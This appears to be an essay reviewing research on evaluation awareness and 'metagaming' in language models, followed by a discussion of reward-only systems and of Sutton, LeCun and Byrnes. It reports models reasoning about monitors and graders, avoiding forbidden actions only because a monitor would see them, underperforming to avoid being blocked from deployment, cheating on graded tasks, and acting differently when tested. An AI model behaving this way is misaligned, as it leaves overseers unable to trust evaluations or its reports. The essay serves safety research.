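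Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) later examined this stage more closely in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the model never wrote that it was in an alignment test, so it wasn't making that claim everywhere. They also measured *metagaming*, a broader category that covers any reasoning about rewards, graders or monitors outside the story of the task. Metagaming rose in both alignment and capability tests.

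Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming. In a task that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming became more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives mattered more. In another test, the model was told either that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment or that scoring below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only when high scores would prevent deployment, which gave the model a reason to underperform.

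Some of the reasoning clearly predicts the consequences of an action. In one example, the instructions prohibited using code. The model considered using it anyway, reasoned that a monitor would see the tool calls, and decided against it. This prediction appears in words, unlike similar predictions that a probe could find inside a network.

Pretraining probably supplied the necessary knowledge of monitors and graders, and reward training led the model to use it more. The experiment can't show how much each stage contributed, because nobody trained a comparable network without text about AI testing. But it undermines the idea that model-free training keeps a system ignorant of its overseers, because the model already had relevant knowledge and model-free training increased its reasoning about oversight.

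The changes after this stage are harder to interpret. By the time OpenAI deployed o3, metagaming in the log task had fallen from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent, and in the threshold test it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the drop in the log task could mean the model had learned to act well for the right reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

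METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how it was scored.

### Newer measurements

Models could recognise many tests before the most recent rounds of reward training. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which nine models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. All nine labelled too many transcripts as tests. The researchers asked the models directly, so the study does not show how often models recognise tests unprompted.

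Most later measurements show awareness of tests rising. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. But Apollo Research found, as Forkast reported, that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may be less aware of tests, or it may only mention them less often.

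Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by examining activations. *where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that such work caught Anthropic's Mythos model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace in its written reasoning. Anthropic now reports a measure based on internal evidence. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far an internal recognition of the test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more:

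| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

This is closer to evidence that the system uses a model, because a high score requires a link between the internal state and an action. But the link is a judge's interpretation. cheema also complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

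In real use, explicit reasoning of this kind is much rarer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. Realistic tests also reduce it. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed real conversations using a new model and found about as much test awareness as in actual use. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that inconsistent simulated tool responses can still reveal a test, and that more capable models spot such flaws more easily.

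### Whether awareness changes behaviour

If a model recognised a test but acted as it otherwise would, its recognition would provide little evidence about foresight. The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which inserting statements of awareness into models' reasoning had little effect on their benchmark behaviour, and another in which awareness made a model refuse more requests. It also cites the 2025 experiments on o3, in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions.

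In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings they met while working, then compared the results with similar decisions in real use. If the models behaved well only under observation, they should have done better in the test. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

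The models seemed to fail because they misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they took the warning for a planted instruction that they should resist. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right aim substantially improved its results, and telling it the wrong aim made them substantially worse.

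This suggests that the models act on a prediction of what the evaluator wants, and that the prediction is often wrong. But the intervention names an aim in the prompt, which also works as an instruction, and this weakens the evidence. An agent told that a test is about respecting warnings may respect them without predicting anyone's reaction.

One recent model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, did respond to being told plainly that it was in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempted the model to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. peralice calls the result very tentative, and the test covered a single task. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so it may have had its effect in the same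 way as naming the aim did in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment.

Either training stage can affect such behaviour on its own. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained models to predict invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety tests without mentioning that they were being tested. The training used no reward, so learning to predict text was enough to change how the models behaved when tested.

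*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study of reward training by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude on the most badly designed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The model may have been reacting to a cue without planning, like the gridworld agent that crossed the yellow tile only when its supervisor was away. But unlike that agent, it recognised grading in requests that looked nothing like its training tasks.

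Together, these experiments are good evidence that current language models carry information about their overseers and sometimes use it to choose what to do. They are much weaker evidence of deceptive alignment, which also requires the model to be protecting a goal. A model that tries to score well by guessing what a grader wants is closer to the sycophant in Ajeya Cotra's analogy.

### Systems trained on reward alone

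Systems that never learned from text are better evidence of what reward can do by itself. The strongest examples come from games and robotics.

OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 with PPO by playing against itself, and beat the world champions in 2019. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and its designers supplied extra rewards for intermediate achievements. In 2023, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues described Swift, a racing drone whose controller learned with PPO in a simulator. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. But it had trained for that track, and the researchers had corrected the simulator with data from real flights.

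DeepNash is the system most relevant to deception. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained it to play Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the rank of their opponent's pieces. It used a model-free algorithm, started from random play and never searched ahead. On an online platform, it won 84 per cent of its games against expert players and reached the top three. It also bluffed. In one game it chased a stronger piece with a weak one, as if its own were the strongest on the board, and so lured out the opponent's spy.

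Reward alone can therefore produce expert play that misleads people. It's unclear whether DeepNash represents what its opponents believe, because training makes a bluff that often wins more likely whether or not it does. Like the other two systems, it has one narrow skill, and what it has learned about people is limited to how they move Stratego pieces.

Self-play makes these successes possible, at least in games. Two random players are evenly matched, so one of them usually wins, and the result provides a training signal. A randomly initialized language model would have no such signal. Choosing among 50,000 tokens at random, it would produce a particular five-token answer about three times in 10²⁴ attempts, so in practice every answer in every group sampled for GRPO would receive a reward of zero.

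DeepSeek's R1-Zero (2025) began with a network that had already learned to predict trillions of tokens, although its developers skipped the usual next stage of imitating worked solutions. Reward training then raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 per cent to 71 per cent. No published system has reached comparable general ability in language from rewards alone. This doesn't prove that it can't be done, because pretraining takes so much less computation that developers have little reason to try.

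### Sutton, LeCun and Byrnes

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard reinforcement learning textbook, wants agents that predict what will happen in the world, though he is often taken to favour reward over prediction. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models are a dead end because they imitate people and have no goal in the world. He also objected that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The agent he wants has a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving its state and a transition model. It learns the transition model from everything it senses, and reward is only a small part of that.

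The experiments on language-model agents show that his claim about prediction is too strong for text environments, where such agents can learn to predict an error message or the next page. His objection that a language model in use doesn't learn from being surprised holds up better, because the agents in those experiments learned from their wrong predictions during training, before anyone used them.

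Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and then founded a company that builds world models, gives reward an even smaller role. He wants systems to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data by predicting abstract features and ignoring unpredictable detail. In talks in 2025, he advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a learned model. He would use reward only to correct the model or the critic when a plan failed to produce the predicted outcome.

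The best support for LeCun's view is V-JEPA 2, which he and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from fewer than 62 hours of recorded robot movements. Robot arms in two laboratories could then use it to pick up and place objects by planning towards a picture of the goal, without any reward. For these tasks the researchers had to supply pictures of intermediate steps, so the system depended on people for part of the plan. Its skills are far narrower than those of the language models he criticises.

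In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues that language models owe most of their ability to imitating people, and that a more powerful kind of AI will eventually resemble the brain. Such a system would learn a world model by predicting its sensory inputs, while a critic trained on reward would evaluate its possible plans. It would therefore be model-based and able to plan ahead.

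Byrnes thinks this makes the choice of reward more important for safety than the choice between model-free and model-based training. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) considers rewards that depend only on what an AI visibly does. If overseers penalise theft whenever they catch it, a system with foresight can learn that getting caught is bad rather than that theft is bad. Byrnes wants rewards that also depend on what the system is thinking, by analogy with human social instincts, but nobody yet knows how to build them reliably.

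Qi and colleagues' experiment partly fits Byrnes's argument, since rewards that depended on a grader led the model to misbehave when it saw one. But it kept refusing harmful requests when it saw no grader, even after extensive reward for cheating. Byrnes's argument mainly concerns systems that get their goals from reward, and a language model also gets dispositions from the text it learned to predict and from its earlier training.
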